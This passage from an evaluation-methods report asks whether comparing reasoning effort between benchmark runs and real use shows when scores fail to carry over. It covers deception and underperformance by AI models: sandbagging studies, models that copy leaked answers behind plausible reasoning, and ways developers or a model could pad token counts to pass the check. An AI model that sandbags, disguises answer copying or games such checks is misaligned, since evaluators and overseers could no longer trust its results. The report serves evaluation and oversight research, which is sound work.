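| Effort agrees | Gemini 3.8 Flash used about 3% more reasoning per step at its top setting on the Rails tickets, with no clear change in score | GPT-6 Astra's runs at low and xhigh in ARC Prize's Standard harness cost within 3% of each other but scored 17.5% and 59.3% |

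All four cells compare one test setup with another, so they illustrate the logic but can't show how often each combination occurs in real use.

Fable's result held even though its effort doubled, so a result can carry over without consistent effort. Astra's result in ARC Prize's harness shows that consistent effort does not guarantee that a result will carry over, at least if effort is measured by cost. At the low effort setting, Astra probably spent less on reasoning before each action but took more actions overall. An evaluator who had also recorded output tokens per action might have noticed this difference.

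Gemini is a better example of agreement because the similarity goes beyond the amount of reasoning. Kryukov and colleagues found that it failed at exactly the same points at both settings on 16 of the 20 tickets. It succeeded in three fewer runs at the higher setting, all on tickets it had solved in two of three attempts at the lower setting, which looks like ordinary variation.

Similar gaps in cost can also accompany quite different changes in score. Kryukov and colleagues reran DeepSeek 4.1 Flash in a more secure environment after they found that its first score at max was invalid. At the default setting, the cost rose 2.4-fold, from $9.69 to $23, and the model solved 7 of 60 runs both times. At max, the cost rose 2.2-fold, from $15.29 to $33, and the number of solved runs fell from 22 to 10. Kryukov and colleagues don't explain why the reruns cost more. A check based on cost would have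 flagged both original results, although only the score at max was wrong.

Readers can't tell whether a benchmark score is too high or too low just from knowing whether the model used more or less effort than in real use, because more effort doesn't always raise scores. GPT-5.6 Sol used six times as many tokens in the official ARC-AGI-3 harness as in OpenAI's but scored about a third as high. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* reports that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large comparison of AI agents.

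### The same length with a different strategy

A leaked answer can raise a score without changing how long the model reasons. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* reports that all eight models scored 11.4 to 29.5 points lower at the same effort setting after the leaked fixes were removed from SWE-Bench Pro. The paper doesn't compare token use between the two versions, so this example shows only that a model's strategy can change while the effort setting stays the same.

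In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning length in small models trained on the same mathematics problems with and without leaked answers. The leaked answers appeared in the prompts, disguised as problem numbers. Models trained with the leak learned to copy the answer but still wrote reasoning that looked like an attempt to solve the problem. Reasoning length changed in similar ways for both kinds of model during training, so it didn't show which ones were copying.

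Their alternative measure, TRACE, measures how early the reasoning is enough to get the reward. The researchers cut the reasoning off at several points, make the model answer immediately at each one, and record how often the answer earns the reward. The score is the area under the resulting curve. The table gives invented figures for two models that both write 1,000 reasoning tokens and always finish with an answer the grader accepts.

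| Share of reasoning kept | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | 36% |
| Copies the answer | 70% | 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The averages approximate the area under each curve. The token ratio between these models is 1, yet one of them hardly needs its reasoning.

In one mathematics experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, TRACE detected copied answers with an F1 score near 1.0, the best possible value. (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.) A much larger language model that checked the reasoning for signs of cheating levelled off at about 0.7. On programming tasks, TRACE reached about 0.6, while the model checking the reasoning stayed below 0.1.

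Few outside evaluators could use TRACE on a commercial model, because it requires the full reasoning text and a way to cut the reasoning off and force an answer. Providers that hide reasoning don't normally offer these. TRACE also requires a grader, and it can't be applied to a response without reasoning. A high score may only mean that the question is easy, so Wang and colleagues compare it with the same model's average score before training. Outside evaluators usually don't have access to that earlier version. They can more practically test for a recalled answer by editing the question so that the correct answer changes.

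### Whether effort reveals sandbagging

A model that underperforms on purpose might give up early and use fewer tokens. It might also work out the correct answer and then give a different one, which could take as long as an honest attempt or slightly longer. The little evidence available doesn't suggest a general rule for how deliberate underperformance affects reasoning effort.

Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, measured the length of reasoning in responses where a model had expressed an intention to underperform. Some of these responses ended in a wrong answer and others in a correct one.

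| Model | Tasks | Mean words, wrong answer | Mean words, correct answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Arithmetic | 260 | 259 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | School mathematics | 303 | 279 | +9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | General knowledge | 342 | 330 | +4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Programming | 343 | 365 | −6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Arithmetic | 465 | 474 | −2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | School mathematics | 448 | 463 | −3% |
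| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge | 478 | 427 | +12% |

Three of the seven differences are statistically significant. Responses with wrong answers were longer in two of those (+9% and +12%) and shorter in the third (−3%). Reasoning length therefore doesn't reliably show whether a model carried out its intention. The comparison doesn't include honest attempts, so it can't show whether sandbagging changes length compared with normal work. Both models are old, and neither is a reasoning model with an effort setting.

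Investigators with much more information than token counts have also struggled to detect sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify those. After up to 160 hours studying transcripts and the models' internal states, the second team classified one model correctly. It missed a sandbagging model and accused all three harmless ones. With additional methods and up to 80 more hours, it classified two of the five correctly.

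The false accusations are more relevant to comparing effort. The harmless models looked suspicious because they had odd habits that didn't affect their scores, and an unexplained effort gap is the same kind of oddity. Taylor and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to estimate detection rates, so the result justifies caution but doesn't show how often such investigations fail.

Sandbagging matters most in tests of dangerous capabilities, and ordinary use includes few comparable tasks, so there may be no normal level of effort to compare with the test. An effort gap can be a reason to read the trajectories, but an evaluator shouldn't report sandbagging because of a gap or rule it out because the token counts match.

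### Equalising token counts to pass the check

If buyers treat an effort ratio near 1 as a sign of quality, developers will have a reason to produce one. A developer could train a model to write about the same amount in both settings. This would remove the gap in tokens but not any other difference between test and use. Filler would be easy to add. Zeng and colleagues removed more than 40% of Kimi K3's reasoning and largely preserved its performance, so much of a token count can be text that contributes little.

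*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* calls reasoning effort a credence good, meaning a product whose buyers can't tell, even afterwards, how much of it they needed. Outsiders can't verify the token counts either, so a dishonest provider could close a gap without any filler by inflating only the counts it reports for ordinary use. A model could in principle do something similar by padding its reasoning whenever it recognised a comparison, though none of the studies discussed here reports this.

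The main way to detect padding is to compare several measures of effort. Suppose a model uses 12,000 output tokens and 18 tool calls in a test but 6,000 tokens and 9 calls in real use. Padding the second run to 12,000 tokens would match the token totals, but the test would still have twice as many tool calls, and the output per call would now be twice as high in real use as in the test. If the model actually generates the extra tokens, they also take time, which the evaluator can measure without relying on the provider. Adding real tool calls and checks to match the test would change how the product works, and users might benefit from it.

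Unannounced matched runs make selective changes harder. The evaluator sends the use versions of the tasks through an ordinary paid account, at irregular times and mixed with other work. To pass in this example, a developer who can't identify these runs would have to either double output across the whole product, which would be expensive, or cut effort in the test, which might lower the score.

These measures are limited because repeated requests from fresh environments may be recognisable as an evaluator's work. A developer could also match tokens, calls and time between benchmark runs and real use while the benchmark score still depends on recalled answers. Unannounced runs therefore need to include some new tasks with graded outcomes.

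### What a flag is worth

How far a warning should change an evaluator's mind depends on how often results fail to carry over and how often the check is wrong. Nobody has measured these rates. For illustration, suppose that 20% of results fail, that the check flags 60% of those, and that it also flags 15% of the rest. Out of 1,000 results, this gives:

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
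| Fails to carry over | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Holds | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The probability that a result is bad is 20% overall, 50% if the check flags it (120 ÷ 240), and about 10.5% if it doesn't (80 ÷ 760). The check misses 40% of the bad results.

The next table changes the assumptions.

| Results that fail | Flagged among failures | Flagged among the rest | Probability of failure after a flag | After no flag |
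|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 15% | 50% | 10.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 15% | 17% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 60% | 15% | 80% | 32% |
| 20% | 40% | 30% | 25% | 18% |
| 20% | 20% | 15% | 25% | 19% |

If failures are rare, most flags are false alarms even if the check's error rates stay the same. The last row could describe a check that developers have learned to pass. It produces as many false alarms as the original check, but an evaluator learns almost nothing when it raises no flag.

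Combining measures may help less than it seems to. In the original example, a second flag with the same error rates would raise the probability of failure from 50% to 80%, but only if the two measures' errors were independent. Errors in output tokens and cost are not independent, because output tokens largely determine cost on tasks with little input. Tool calls are a somewhat better second measure.

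With these illustrative rates, each outcome warrants a different response.

- **Effort differs:** don't rely on the score yet, but don't discard it either. Look for a difference in the settings, limits or harness, read some trajectories from both sides, and grade a sample of tasks under the conditions of use.
- **Effort agrees:** accept the score for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as a trial with a few staff. A 10% risk is too high for a safety decision, which needs direct evidence about outcomes.
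- **Inconclusive:** run more pairs. If that isn't possible, keep the original estimate of 20%, because a wide interval is not agreement.

Comparing costs can help a company decide whether to run the check. Suppose that adopting a model whose score doesn't carry over costs the company $50,000, and that grading enough real tasks to detect this costs $6,000. Without the check, the expected loss from adopting a model ungraded is 20% of $50,000, or $10,000. This is more than the cost of grading, so the company should grade tasks for every model. With the check, the expected loss is $25,000 after a flag and about $5,300 without one, so the company should grade only after a flag.

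For 1,000 such decisions, grading every time would cost $6 million. With the check, 240 rounds of grading would cost $1.44 million and the 80 missed failures would cost $4 million, for a total of $5.44 million. The check therefore saves $560 per decision before its own cost. Running 340 pairs cost between about $80 and $380 in the cheaper example given earlier, which would leave a small net saving. For an expensive model on hard tasks, the pairs cost $13,000, so grading the outcomes directly would be much cheaper.

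The Rails results allow a rough trial of the check on real data, with each model's top setting standing in for the test and its default for real use. If a cost difference of more than 10% counts as a gap, the check flags eight of the nine models that Kryukov and colleagues ran at two settings. These include all four whose scores clearly or probably changed, but also four of the five whose scores showed no clear change. If only a doubling of cost counts, the check still flags all four models whose scores changed and raises just one false alarm. But choosing that threshold after seeing the scores makes the check look better than it is, and the Rails team deliberately selected settings that differ in effort. The example is most useful as a warning that a narrow margin may flag nearly every model.

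### A study that could supply real rates

In a validation study, each case would be one model's published score on one benchmark, paired with one deployment. For each case, the researchers would run the matched comparison, record whether the check flagged the result, and then use graded real tasks to find out whether the result carried over to the deployment. The people grading the outcomes shouldn't know which results the check flagged.

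*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* is a good example to follow for the procedure, although it concerns rates of misbehaviour rather than effort. OpenAI fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 and registered its hypotheses in advance. A study of effort would have to fix the measure of effort, the margin and the definition of failure before anyone saw how the models performed in real use.

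A study of effort would also need a simple method to compare against. In OpenAI's study, the forecasts beat a prediction of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. A study of effort should also report large and small changes separately, because whether the check looks useful could depend on how many of each it includes.

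The most important alternative to an effort consistency check is reading the test's settings. An evaluator who sees that a test used max effort and a special harness already has reason to doubt the score, without running anything. If the check can't predict failures better than a list of such differences, there is no reason to run it. The study should therefore include many cases where the settings and harness match, and report error rates for those separately.

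The number of cases depends mainly on how rare failures are. To estimate a detection rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, the researchers need

0.6 × 0.4 × (1.96 ÷ 0.10)² ≈ 92

results that fail to carry over. If 20% of results fail, that means about 460 results altogether. With 340 pairs each, the study would need about 156,000 pairs, at a cost of roughly $37,000 to $175,000 for cheap runs, plus the cost of grading. Results from the same model or benchmark tend to resemble one another, so the cases should come from many of both, and even 460 may be too few. Separate detection rates for each cause of a gap would require about 92 failures per cause.

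A smaller pilot could use coding tasks, which can be graded easily with automatic tests. The resulting error rates might not apply to open-ended work, where the check would be most useful, so the full study would also need experts to grade open-ended tasks.

The researchers should tell a random selection of developers about the effort comparison in advance and test the others without notice. If the detection rate is lower among the developers who knew, the difference would show how much value the check loses once people start to rely on it.
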